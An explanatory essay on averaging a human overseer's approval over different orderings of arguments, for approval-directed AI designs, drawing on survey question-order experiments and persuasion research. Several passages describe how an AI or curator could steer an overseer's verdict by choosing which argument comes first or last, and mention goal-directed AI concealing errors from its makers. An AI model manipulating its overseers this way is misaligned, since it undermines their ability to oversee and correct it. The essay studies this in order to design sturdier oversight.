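# Averaging an overseer's verdict over different orderings of the arguments

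## The proposal and the problem it answers

An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs some standard for what the person wants. Under one family of standards, the system should do what the person would approve of after reflection, which may differ from what they first say. But people consider arguments and facts one after another, and the order may change the opinion they reach. Order-averaging is a proposal to deal with this by defining the person's considered verdict as the average of the verdicts they would reach after considering the same arguments in many different orders. The method comes from survey research, where question order can shift answers, as it did when pollsters asked Americans about admitting Communist journalists.

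### Approval-directed agents

The clearest example of an AI that would need such a definition is a design by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay he first posted in December 2014, Christiano imagines an AI, Arthur, guided by the approval of a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", and always takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed AI, which pursues an objective of its own and, if that objective is wrong, has a reason to conceal the mistake from its makers. If Hugh were apathetic and judged proposals only superficially, Christiano expects that Arthur would merely behave lackadaisically and people would soon notice.

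Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action instead of asking him to rate it, and a hypothetical overseer can think much more than a real one. He can spend a very long time on each decision, judge tiny steps inside a computation, and use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. Christiano's rule therefore uses reflective approval, the rating Hugh would give after considering the action at length, rather than immediate approval, the rating he would give at first sight.

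Hugh rates each action between 0 and 1, and Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show how much depends on the way Hugh assigns these ratings. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty to needless caution. He can also reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur knows to be safe. Either way, the ratings have to reflect the stakes, and this matters for any scheme that averages them.

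In one version of the proposal, for an AI that can answer questions in ordinary language, Christiano takes "at length" to mean a few hours. The designers would ask the AI to suppose that Hugh understood the situation and had that long to rate how good the action is on the scale from 0 to 1. Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long time because prolonged thinking might change Hugh's priorities. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. An even more conservative version would give him a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

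These wordings specify a person, a question, a scale, a length of time and a desk, but not the order in which Hugh meets the arguments. Either of two orderings of the same ten arguments would fit into the same three hours. A critic in a later forum discussion argued more broadly that somebody must still specify what considering an action at length consists of, or the AI must learn it. The critic was therefore unsure that approval-direction is much more robust than its alternatives.

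### The same arguments in a different order

The omission matters if the order of the arguments can change a person's final views. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that it might, in discussing a related metaethical view he calls idealizing subjectivism. On that view, what is valuable relative to you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. The idealization usually includes full information, and Carlsmith points out that there are many routes from an actual person to a fully informed one. If you learn a certain fact, read a certain novel or have a certain experience before the others, you may arrive at very different values than if you had taken them in reverse, even though you go through all of them either way. Much of ordinary life works like this. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, and before long you are in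 Delaware reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

Carlsmith doubts that full information would remove the influence of the order in which someone hears the arguments because, on the view he is examining, values have no independent truth for reflection to track. We can test someone's estimate of the time by checking a clock, but if reflection is what makes a value the right one for you, there is nothing independent to check the result against. Knowing every fact also doesn't tell you how to settle a conflict between two things you care about for their own sake, so whatever you happened to hear first may settle it.

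Carlsmith presents this argument as showing only that path dependence is possible. He grants that the routes might converge, so that, obvious missteps aside, the order in which a person learns and reflects makes little difference. Finding out how often verdicts actually depend on order requires experiments.

A consideration is one argument or fact, taken in as a unit, that bears on whether to approve an action. An ordering is one sequence of all the considerations. An order effect is a difference in verdict that comes only from the ordering.

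### The curator

A person or an AI has to choose the considerations, put them in order and present them to the overseer. We can call whoever does this the curator.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the curator's power in *Humans are not agents*. He imagines someone who does not want to live beyond a hundred but who, in every year of life, wants to survive to the next. These long-term and short-term preferences conflict, and the person has no settled view about which should win. You control this person's diary and can send them to Professor R. T. Long, who recommends following long-term preferences, or to Paul Kurtz, who recommends attending to short-term ones. The person will argue for a while with whichever philosopher they meet first, then accept his recommendation and never change their mind, whoever they meet afterwards. Armstrong also stipulates that the person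 must meet someone, so you cannot avoid responsibility for the outcome. He adds that the case can apply to AIs, since a system that helps people while still learning what they prefer will have many opportunities to shape those preferences.

Armstrong's example assumes total persistence. A real overseer would presumably be less extreme, but when two options are close, a weaker effect is enough for a curator to change which one wins. Suppose an AI that advises a city proposes cutting the night buses to fund a clinic. The overseer hears one argument for the proposal (the clinic would treat people who now go without care) and one against (people who work nights would lose their way home), then gives a rating. This overseer shows primacy, meaning that what they hear first has more influence; the opposite tendency is recency. They rate the proposal 0.7 if they hear about the clinic first and 0.4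 if they hear about the night workers first. They rate leaving the buses alone at 0.5 in either case. The numbers are illustrative.

An AI that starts with the argument about the clinic will cut the buses, and one that starts with the argument about the night workers will keep them. In both cases the overseer has heard every consideration, none of them false, and has reflected for as long as the definition requires. This error is harder to spot than the apathy Christiano discusses, because an apathetic Hugh produces a visibly feeble assistant, whereas an overseer who has heard only one ordering has no second verdict to compare with their own.

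The essay on Arbital argues that if Christiano's agent, Arthur, learns from examples of Hugh's ratings, it would not try to manipulate them, because it acts on a prediction of what Hugh will say and does not try to bring about a high rating. If this is right, Arthur has no motive to arrange the arguments in its own favour. However, the prediction must still assume some order. Christiano also wants Arthur to be able to advise Hugh in real time and help define better overseers, and advice has to be given in some order. An AI could therefore determine the verdict through the order of the arguments without aiming to. An AI with its own objectives, or a person with an interest in the clinic, could do so deliberately.

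A similar worry came up in the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, holds that a person's morality unfolds from their present beliefs and may differ from them. A reader objected that a general AI should then be able to steer this unfolding to just about any conclusion through persuasion. The reply was that the unfolding has to be more robust than "anything a superintelligence can convince you of". Averaging over orderings is one attempt to provide some of that robustness.

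### The average, in words and as a formula

The order-averaged verdict is the mean of the overseer's verdicts over a stated distribution of orderings. Let C be a set of n considerations. For each ordering p of C, let V(p) be the rating the overseer gives after hearing the considerations in that order, and let q(p) be the weight on that ordering. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Then:

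**order-averaged verdict of C = Σ q(p) × V(p), summed over all orderings p of C**

There are n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). If all of them are equally likely, q(p) = 1/n! and the formula gives the plain mean. A designer might choose other weights, such as zero for orderings in which a rebuttal comes before the claim it rebuts.

For the night buses, n is 2 and the average is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55. This is above the 0.5 for leaving the buses alone, so the AI goes ahead with the cut. It would do so whichever consideration the curator wanted to put first, because the average includes both orderings, with weights the curator does not set.

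Christiano's rule already contains a similar average. Arthur maximizes an *expected* rating, so if Arthur is unsure which order the hypothetical Hugh would hear, the expectation weights each order's verdict by the probability Arthur assigns to that order. This has the same form as order-averaging, with Arthur's probabilities in place of q. But nobody chose those weights, and Arthur can change them. Once Arthur has decided to open with the clinic, he assigns all the probability to a single ordering, and the expected rating is 0.7. Order-averaging keeps Christiano's expectation but fixes the weights on the orderings in advance.

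The procedure is hard to carry out because the number of orderings grows quickly. Three considerations have 6 orderings, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. The formula also requires an overseer who comes fresh to every ordering. This is impossible even with two considerations, because someone who has heard the clinic first cannot then hear the night workers first as though for the first time. The problem is less serious than it sounds, since Hugh's ratings in Christiano's framework are hypothetical from the start, but most of the verdicts in the sum would be predictions.

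### Where the idea comes from

No founding paper sets out this procedure in full. The proposal combines survey practice with scattered remarks about idealized reflection, most of them made for other purposes.

Carlsmith briefly mentions a similar idea. His options for handling idealized selves that disagree include averaging between them, picking one at random, and having them vote or negotiate, but he doubts that any of these escapes the indeterminacy that made them necessary. A commenter on *Humans are not agents* addressed orderings more directly, suggesting that the person be told that their preference depends on which philosopher they meet. Where ordering matters, the person could see several orderings or, if feasible, the reactions of simulated copies of themselves to every possible ordering. The commenter hoped that this would prompt a new judgment from the person. Averaging instead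 uses the same information to settle the disagreement on the person's behalf, and they need not be told that there was one. Someone replied to the commenter that they doubted most people have any articulated preferences at the higher level the suggestion relied on.

The idea of surveying all the orderings also appears in an exchange with Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of plans to extrapolate human values. Someone asked him whether he believed that people could end up anywhere depending on the order of the arguments, with no clusters in the map of possible orders. He said yes, but added that the map might instead have clusters that are morally irrelevant, because human minds were never designed to hear all possible moral arguments. If most orderings led people to endorse voluntary extinction, averaging would produce that conclusion, and Dai asked whether anybody would accept it.

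Philosophers had already encountered a version of this problem in theories that define a person's good as what an ideal version of that person would advise. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews objections that the philosopher David Sobel published in 1994. (CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on suitably extrapolated human preferences.) Sobel held that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He thought the most plausible remedy was an advisor who lives every life in turn, forgets each one afterward, and recovers all the memories at the end. But he argued that this advisor might be unable to judge the lives properly from that new perspective, or might go insane.

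The post itself turns to a "parliament" model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. No version has to live more than one life, so amnesia is unnecessary. Order-averaging could similarly assign one simulated overseer to each ordering, then average their verdicts instead of having them vote and trade.

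Picking one ordering at random is similar to averaging over all of them. The forum contributor orthonormal imagined a thousand emulated copies of Christiano living together and discussing what an AI should do until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. Orthonormal conceded that slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different futures, but said that an honest random draw from among these futures would still be a pretty good outcome. In the night bus example, however, a random ordering leads to the cut half the time, while the average leads to it every time.

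### Two questions

Averaging removes the curator's control over the order of the arguments. But somebody still has to choose the set C that the formula starts from, and a curator who can no longer put the clinic first might still add a second argument for it.

The other question is whether the average hides something about the overseer's values. One overseer might rate the bus proposal at 0.55 in both orders, while another gives it 0.9 with the clinic first and 0.2 with the night workers first. Both average 0.55, so the AI cuts the buses in both cases, even though the spread (the distance between the verdicts from different orderings) is zero for the first overseer and 0.7 for the second. This may be the right result. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes a man, Bob, who regards some influences on his mind as morally valid and others as invalid. Bob considers his religious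 upbringing an invalid influence, but it still biases how he weighs values without his knowledge. Many overseers would presumably consider the order of the arguments invalid too, in which case the average cancels a bias they would reject. This reasoning is harder to apply to the person in Armstrong's example, who had no settled view before the first meeting for the order to bias.

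## What survey researchers do about question order

The best-known order effect in survey research comes from early in the Cold War, when pollsters asked Americans whether Communist journalists should be free to report from the United States and whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the results in 1950, and Stuart Armstrong summarises them in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. When the question about Communist journalists came first, 36% of respondents said yes to it, and 66% then said yes to the question about American journalists. When the question about American journalists came first, 90% said yes to it, and 73% then said yes to the question about Communist journalists.

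Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment about thirty years later and reported it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Smith (1982) broke their results down further in *Conditional Order Effects*. His counts imply that 57% of respondents would admit Russian reporters when that question came first, and 76% when it came second. For American reporters, the figures were 83% and 66%. The column headings in Smith's table contradict his text about which order is which, so these figures follow the text, which agrees with the 1950 result. The effect on the question about Russian reporters was still large, though it had fallen from 37 points to 19.

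The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just said Moscow should admit American reporters find it awkward to refuse Russian reporters, and those who have just refused the Russians find it hard to insist on access for Americans. Smith's breakdown fits this. Among people who would admit Russian reporters, at least 96% also wanted access for Americans, whichever question came first. Among people who would refuse the Russians, 40% wanted access for Americans if the American question came first, but only 22% did if the Russian question came first. The comparison is slightly rough because the order also changes who refuses the Russians.

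Evenhandedness affects other subjects too. In a 1982 survey that Smith describes, 43% of respondents strongly favoured a compulsory year of national service for young men when that question came first, and 33% did when it followed the same question about young women. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures*, looked for this kind of effect, and for one involving questions on abortion, among 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. The strength of the evenhandedness effect varied with the country's culture. Education did not moderate either effect, so more schooling seems to offer no protection. These results don't show whether hours of reflection would, since people usually answer survey questions within seconds.

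### The split ballot

The standard way to detect an order effect is a split-ballot experiment. Researchers randomly divide one sample into two halves. One half answers question A and then question B, and the other half answers the same questions, worded identically, in reverse order. Because the division is random, the halves should start out with similar opinions. The researchers then compare the two halves' answers to each question. If the answers differ by more than sampling error would normally produce, they attribute the difference to the order.

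Gallup ran such an experiment in September 1997, and *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) describes it. Half of 1,002 respondents said whether they thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then answered the same question about Al Gore. The other half began with Gore. The share who said yes for Clinton was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, it was 68% and 60%. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 6 points only about one time in twenty, so both shifts are probably real. Gore led Clinton by 18 points in the first answers and by 3 points in the second.

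The first answers may not be the true ones, even though nothing in the interview about the other man has yet influenced them. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a factual question, such as what someone earns per hour, has a true value that a researcher could in principle look up elsewhere. There is no such record for an opinion question, so a split ballot can show only whether two versions of a questionnaire agree. If they disagree, the researcher learns that the answers are sensitive to the difference, but usually not which version is better.

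### Four kinds of order effect

*Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) distinguishes four kinds of effect by how the two percentages change when a question moves from first place to second. The table gives one Gallup experiment for each kind. Its percentages come from Wang and Busemeyer's reanalysis and exclude people who gave no clear answer, so the Clinton and Gore figures differ slightly from those above.

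| Kind of effect | Questions | When the question came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the two figures move closer together | Is Clinton honest and trustworthy? Is Gore? (1997) | Clinton 53%, Gore 76% | Clinton 59%, Gore 67% |
| Contrast: the two figures move further apart | Is Newt Gingrich honest and trustworthy? Is Bob Dole? (1995) | Gingrich 48%, Dole 69% | Gingrich 41%, Dole 71% |
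| Additive: both figures rise | Do many or almost all white people dislike black people? Do many or almost all black people dislike white people? (1996) | White people 42%, black people 46% | White people 54%, black people 56% |
| Subtractive: both figures fall | Should the baseball player Pete Rose be eligible for the Hall of Fame? Should Shoeless Joe Jackson? (1999) | Rose 66%, Jackson 48% | Rose 54%, Jackson 36% |

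Question order can also change the answers to only one of two questions. In October 2003, Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans favoured letting gay couples enter legal agreements with the same rights as marriage. The figure was 45% when the question came immediately after one about gay marriage. Support for gay marriage was about the same in either order. Kalton and Schuman note that many experiments found no order effect, even with closely related questions.

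Moore's categories describe how the percentages move but don't explain why, and the cause can be hard to establish. Schuman and Presser found that fewer people approved of abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had first been asked about abortion for a birth defect. They suggested that respondents mentally subtract the birth-defect case from the general question. But Smith points out that approval fell by 13 points both among people who accepted abortion for birth defects and among people who rejected it, and the second group had nothing to subtract.

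The Clinton and Gore result suggests that in Christiano's design, the order in which Hugh rates the actions could matter as well as the order of the arguments. Arthur compares the ratings and picks the action with the highest one. If Hugh rated cutting the night buses and then, in the same sitting, rated leaving them alone, the first rating could affect the second, just as the answer about Clinton affected the answer about Gore. A designer can avoid this by imagining a separate Hugh for each action. Otherwise the ratings need to be averaged over both orders.

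### A regularity in the answers

Wang and Busemeyer asked whether order effects follow a general law. They borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two measurements can change the results. In their model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer is a direction (or, in larger versions, a set of directions). The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, on that direction. After the person answers, the arrow points along the answer they gave, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from that new direction.

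In their worked example, the chance of a yes is 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore when each comes first. The two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart, so after either answer to one question, the chance of a yes to the other is one half. If Gore comes first, Clinton's total is 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50, and the same calculation gives Gore 0.50 if Clinton comes first. Gore's 26-point lead disappears when each comes second, which exaggerates the narrowing that Gallup found.

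A model with adjustable angles can fit many results after the fact. The better test is a prediction that holds for any angles and any starting belief, which Wang and Busemeyer call the QQ equality (QQ stands for "quantum question"). For two yes-or-no questions A and B:

**P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)**

In words, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in either order. Let A and B be the operations that project the arrow onto a yes to each question, and let I be the operation that leaves it alone. With A first, the probability of two yeses is the expected value of ABA in the person's belief state, and the probability of two noes is the expected value of (I − A)(I − B)(I − A). Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A, and the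 two terms add up to I − A − B + AB + BA. Swapping A and B leaves this sum unchanged, so the probability of matching answers doesn't depend on the order. Neither does the probability of different answers, since the two probabilities add up to 1.

The Gallup data on Clinton and Gore fit the equality almost exactly. When the Clinton question came first, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers about the two men, compared with 22.5% when the Gore question came first. The order did affect how many said yes to both, which was 49% with Clinton first and 56% with Gore first. The shares giving different answers in the two orders were 40.3% and 40.6% for Gingrich and Dole, and 17.9% and 19.8% for racial hostility. Two laboratory experiments were also consistent with the equality, but they had fewer than 120 people in each order and could have missed a sizeable violation. In 2014 Wang, Busemeyer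 and two colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and reported strong support for it. According to Wang and Busemeyer, standard Bayesian and Markov models can be made to produce order effects but do not generally predict the equality.

The baseball questions failed the test badly. With Rose first, 34% of respondents gave different answers about the two players, and with Jackson first only 19% did. Wang and Busemeyer expected this, because their proof assumes that nothing except the answer to the first question affects the second. But the interviewers also read out background before each question, saying that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken money to help fix the 1919 World Series. An overseer who hears a series of considerations also gets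 new information at every step, so the QQ equality gives us little reason to expect a similar regularity in the overseer's verdicts. The equality also concerns yes-or-no answers, while Hugh gives ratings. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* extends the approach to rating scales, but with new models.

Where the equality holds, survey researchers have a figure that does not depend on the order. Smith's counts for the journalists experiment can serve as an extra check. About 10% of respondents gave different answers about Russian and American reporters in one order and about 12% in the other, a gap well within sampling error. So in either order nearly nine in ten wanted the same rule for both countries, but the order affected whether they wanted to admit both groups of reporters or neither.

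*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* goes further and concludes from such results that order effects are not biases to correct. The equality doesn't establish this, because a bias can be perfectly regular, like that of a clock that is always ten minutes fast.

### Rotation

Survey researchers use a split ballot to detect an order effect, and rotation to keep a single ordering from influencing the whole sample in the same direction. In rotation, a computer either shuffles a list of questions for each respondent or starts the list at a different point. It stores the order along with the answers, and the researchers publish one percentage for each question, pooled over all the orders.

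In the questionnaire for its political typology survey, Pew Research Center (2026) tells the programmer to randomize the order of two screens of questions about national problems, randomize the items within each screen, and include the randomizations in the data file. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, gives similar instructions for a pilot survey (ANES, 2024). Its programmers must record all random assignments and randomize independently unless told otherwise. With this record, researchers can sort the answers by order and look for an order effect, as in a split ballot. They could not tell from the pooled percentage alone whether an opinion was the same in every order or changed completely.

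In the journalists experiment, if half the sample hears each order, the pooled support for admitting Communist journalists is the average of 36% and 73%, or 54.5%. Rotating the order spreads its influence over the sample, but doesn't make anyone's answer independent of it, since every respondent still hears one question before the other. The pooled figure is fairer than the figure from either order alone in the sense that a sponsor can no longer get a majority against the Communists by choosing which question comes first.

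Averaging over question orders can make a result more accurate only if there is a true answer for it to approach. Kalton and Schuman describe British surveys that asked people which newspapers and magazines on a long list they had looked at. When weekly publications came last, their reported readership was only three-quarters of what it was when they came first. Suppose that people read weeklies as often as they report when weeklies come first, and that they tire of the list later on. Rotating the order would then remove most of the bias in comparing weeklies with dailies, but it would still understate how much people read, because every title would come near the end for some respondents.

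An average over different orders can be worse than the result from one of them. In an American crime survey, a random half of the respondents answered a long series of questions about safety and the police before reporting whether they had been victims of crime. They reported about 20% more personal crimes than the other half. Kalton and Schuman cite an analysis which concluded that the earlier questions had improved reporting. If so, pooling the two halves would lose half of the improvement. Averaging an overseer's verdicts could have the same effect if the overseer understands a rebuttal only after hearing the claim it answers.

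In its guidance on questionnaires, Pew gives more attention to choosing a sensible order than to randomizing. It advises surveyors to put open-ended questions before closed ones on the same topic, to group questions by topic, and to keep the context similar each time they repeat a question to measure a trend. Researchers who keep the context fixed assume that the bias stays roughly constant between surveys, so that it cancels when they compare the results. Kalton and Schuman consider this assumption reasonable in many cases but warn against relying on it uncritically. They advise measuring an important concept with several questions that differ in form, wording and context. Researchers can then see whether a finding holds across these differences, which a single average would not reveal.

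### Candidates' names on ballots

Survey researchers can publish the results for both orders and let readers judge, but an election has to produce a winner. Some American states therefore rotate the order of candidates' names across precincts or districts, then add up the votes. Officials don't have to decide which order is correct, and they can't help a candidate by listing that person first everywhere.

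The order of options in a survey affects people's choices, though often only slightly. When people read the options on a page, Kalton and Schuman report a slight tendency to favour the first. When an interviewer reads them aloud, the evidence is mixed. One set of experiments with simple questions found a shift of about 2% towards the first option. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments in Gallup telephone surveys and found that order effects mostly favoured the last option. These effects occurred most often in questions that were hard to understand. Voters read the options on a printed ballot rather than hearing them, so a bias towards the first option is the more likely problem.

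A small advantage from being listed first can decide a close race. Suppose that 48% of voters firmly support one candidate, 47% firmly support her opponent, and 5% choose whichever name comes first. She wins by 53% to 47% if her name is first on every ballot, and loses by 52% to 48% if her opponent's is. If each name is first on half of the ballots, and the two halves go to similar voters, the votes of the 5% cancel out and she wins by 50.5% to 49.5%, which matches the preference among voters who had one.

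This is the closest precedent for making a decision by averaging over orderings. It shows that averaging can remove an official's control over the order without anyone having to determine what the undecided voters really want. But it works because the election is supposed to combine the wishes of many people, and most of them would vote the same way whatever the order.

### Many people with one order each

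In all these cases researchers or officials average over people, each of whom meets the questions or names in a single order. The order-averaged verdict is an average over orderings for one person. The two are related. Let Vᵢ(p) be the answer that person i would give under ordering p, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let q(p) again be the weight on that ordering. A survey of N people that assigns orderings at random with those weights estimates:

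**(1/N) × Σ over people i of [Σ over orderings p of q(p) × Vᵢ(p)]**

The part in square brackets is person i's own order-averaged verdict. The survey estimates the population mean of these verdicts, although it observes only one answer from each person. This works because different people answer under different orderings, and random assignment makes each group representative of the whole. Every respondent also sees the questions for the first time, which a real overseer could do only once. The survey does not reveal any particular person's order-averaged verdict.

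In the journalists experiment, support for admitting Communist journalists was 36% when that question came first and 73% when the question about American journalists came first. The simplest interpretation is that 36% of Americans would have said yes in either order, 27% would have said no in either order, and 37% would have said yes only after the American question. But some people may have reacted in the opposite way. At the extreme, 9% would have said yes in either order, 64% only when the American question came first, and 27% only when the Communist question came first, which gives the same totals. The experiment is therefore compatible with order-dependence in anywhere from 37% to 91% of the population.

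The extreme case is unlikely, but opposite reactions do occur. Smith describes a survey that asked people about their confidence in major companies and measured their alienation by how many of six gloomy statements about society they agreed with. Among people who agreed with three statements, 33% had a great deal of confidence in companies when that question came first, and only 10% did when it came after the statements. Among people who agreed with none, confidence rose from 40% to 51.5%, though that group was small. Smith again found a reversal in one group when he compared opinions on taxes before and after questions about government spending. Opposite shifts like these cancel in an overall figure, so the order effect in a population can be much smaller than the effects on the people in it.

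The average also has a different meaning for one person. The pooled 54.5% means that a narrow majority would admit Communist journalists under an equal mix of the two orders. A single respondent who answers yes or no can only average 0, ½ or 1 over the two orders. Anyone whose answer depends on the order gets ½, which doesn't help an AI decide whether to admit the journalists. Armstrong would call this person's values underdetermined. A rating scale gives finer results, such as the 0.55 for the night buses, but the result is still an average of one person's two verdicts and doesn't reflect a majority view.

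To learn how question order affects an individual, researchers have to question the same person more than once. Smith proposed a test-retest design in which respondents answer questions A and B twice, in the sequence ABAB, ABBA, BABA or BAAB. He thought this would let researchers analyze order effects within each respondent, given certain assumptions. One assumption must be that the first round of answers does not determine the second. Pollsters can try to reduce the first round's influence by putting other material in between. The polling newsletter Strength In Numbers gave some respondents two versions of the same policy question, separated by unrelated items so that people would not notice the pairing. It found that many Americans hold contradictory opinions on the same policies, but it varied the wording of the questions rather than their order.

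Researchers disagree about how often people repeat their answer when asked the same question twice. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that for a large class of questions we should expect the same answer the second time, whether or not another question comes in between. They see this as a problem for the quantum account, because its conventional version cannot combine repeated answers with order effects. Busemeyer, who co-wrote that paper, and Wang later asked 325 people one question, then another, then the first again, on 12 sets of issues. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, report that the results supported the quantum prediction that an intervening question can make the repeated answer uncertain.

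Either result is a problem for averaging a real overseer's verdicts. If the overseer repeats the first verdict from memory, the second ordering adds no information and the average is just the first verdict. If the verdict changes, the change may come from the new ordering or from what the overseer heard and said in the first round.

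## How much the order of arguments changes people's judgments

An overseer who hears a case for an action and a case against it is more like a juror than like the respondents in the journalists experiment, whom nobody tried to persuade. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how the order of arguments affects people who hear both sides, and they have found that sometimes the first argument has more influence and sometimes the last.

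### The first argument and the last

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund had college students read a document supporting one side of a controversial issue, then one supporting the other. The document they read first influenced them more, whichever side it took, and Lund proposed a general law of primacy in persuasion. Other researchers mostly accepted the law until 1950, when Cromwell published a study in which the last arguments were more persuasive.

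Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined this question in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia article, many studies found primacy (the first argument has more influence), others found recency (the last one does), and some found neither. A designer who knew the direction of the bias could correct for it directly, for example by giving extra weight to the last argument if the overseer favored the first. But if the direction varies, a fixed correction will sometimes make the bias worse. Averaging over both orders doesn't require knowing the direction.

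LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a 1959 study in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that the direction of the order effect can depend on delay. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the material supporting the plaintiff formed one block and all the material supporting the defendant formed another. Some people read the plaintiff's block first and others the defendant's. Miller and Campbell also varied how long people waited between the blocks, and how long they waited after the second block before giving their opinion. Each wait was either very short or a week.

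When people read the two blocks back to back and gave their opinion a week later, the first block had more influence. When they read the blocks a week apart and gave their opinion immediately after the second, the second had more influence. Neither block had a clear advantage when both waits were short or both were long.

Forgetting seems to explain this. When people read the second block a week after the first, the first has faded while the second is still fresh. When they read both blocks a week before giving their opinion, both have faded by about the same amount, so any advantage of going first can show. But Miller and Campbell also tested how much people remembered, and this did not account for the change in opinion.

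Delay also creates a problem for a designer who averages over orders without fixing the timing. Suppose the night bus overseer behaves like Miller and Campbell's readers, and the curator wants the clinic. In one ordering, the curator presents the clinic first and the night workers immediately afterwards, then asks for a rating a week later. In the other, the curator presents the night workers, waits a week, presents the clinic, and asks for a rating at once. The clinic has the advantage both times, so the average favours it. The formula for the order-averaged verdict treats an ordering as a sequence, but V(p) is well defined only if the designer also specifies the intervals.

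A recent experiment found primacy with numbers instead of arguments. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) asked people for numerical estimates and showed them an anchor, a figure that can pull an estimate towards itself, either before or after the information they needed. The average distance between estimate and anchor was 51% of the distance between the true value and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came last, so the early anchor had a stronger pull. The paper gives the effect size as d = 0.52, or about half a standard deviation, although its means and standard deviations imply something closer to 0.8. An arbitrary number is very different from an argument, so the result may not carry over to arguments.

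### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model to predict when people will show primacy and when they will show recency. In the model, people start from their current position and adjust it after each new piece of information, according to how strongly the information confirms or disconfirms that position (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*). The size of the adjustment also depends on the current position. Someone who already holds a belief strongly will lower it more after evidence against it, and raise it less after evidence for it, than someone who holds it weakly (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

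In a simple version of the rule, r is the current rating, b is the strength of a favourable argument and a is the strength of an unfavourable one, all between 0 and 1.

**After a favourable argument: new rating = r + b × (1 − r)**

**After an unfavourable argument: new rating = r − a × r**

A favourable argument closes a fraction b of the gap between the current rating and 1. An unfavourable argument removes a fraction a of the current rating.

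Suppose the overseer initially rates cutting the night buses at 0.5, both arguments have a strength of 0.6, and the AI will make the cut only if the final rating is above 0.5. If the argument about the clinic comes first, it closes 60% of the gap between the rating and 1, which raises the rating to 0.8. The argument about the night workers then lowers the rating by 60%, to 0.32. In the reverse order, the argument about the night workers lowers the rating to 0.2, and the argument about the clinic then closes 60% of the remaining gap of 0.8, which raises the rating to 0.68.

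| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then night workers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Night workers, then clinic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Average | | | 0.50 |

A curator who sets the order therefore decides whether the AI cuts the buses. Unlike the overseer in the original example, this one shows recency, so a curator who wants the clinic should now mention it last. The two verdicts average 0.50, which reflects the equal strength of the arguments but doesn't clear the threshold. If the argument about the night workers had a strength of 0.5, the verdicts would be 0.40 and 0.70, and the average would be 0.55. The AI would then make the cut, in line with the stronger argument, even though one of the two verdicts is against the cut.

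The final rating is r(1 − a)(1 − b) + b if the overseer hears the favourable argument last, and r(1 − a)(1 − b) + b(1 − a) if they hear it first. The difference is a × b, which is 0.36 in the example. It doesn't depend on the starting rating r, so in this model an overseer with a strong initial opinion is as sensitive to order as one with no opinion. The order effect is largest when both arguments are strong; if a and b are both 0.1, the difference is only 0.01. If both arguments favour the action, the order makes no difference, because each closes its fraction of the remaining gap to 1 whichever comes first.

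A strong enough final argument is still decisive when there are more arguments. However many the overseer has already heard, a final favourable argument of strength 0.6 leaves the rating at 0.6 or above, and a final unfavourable one of the same strength leaves it at 0.4 or below. The curator could therefore get the desired result by choosing only which argument comes last.

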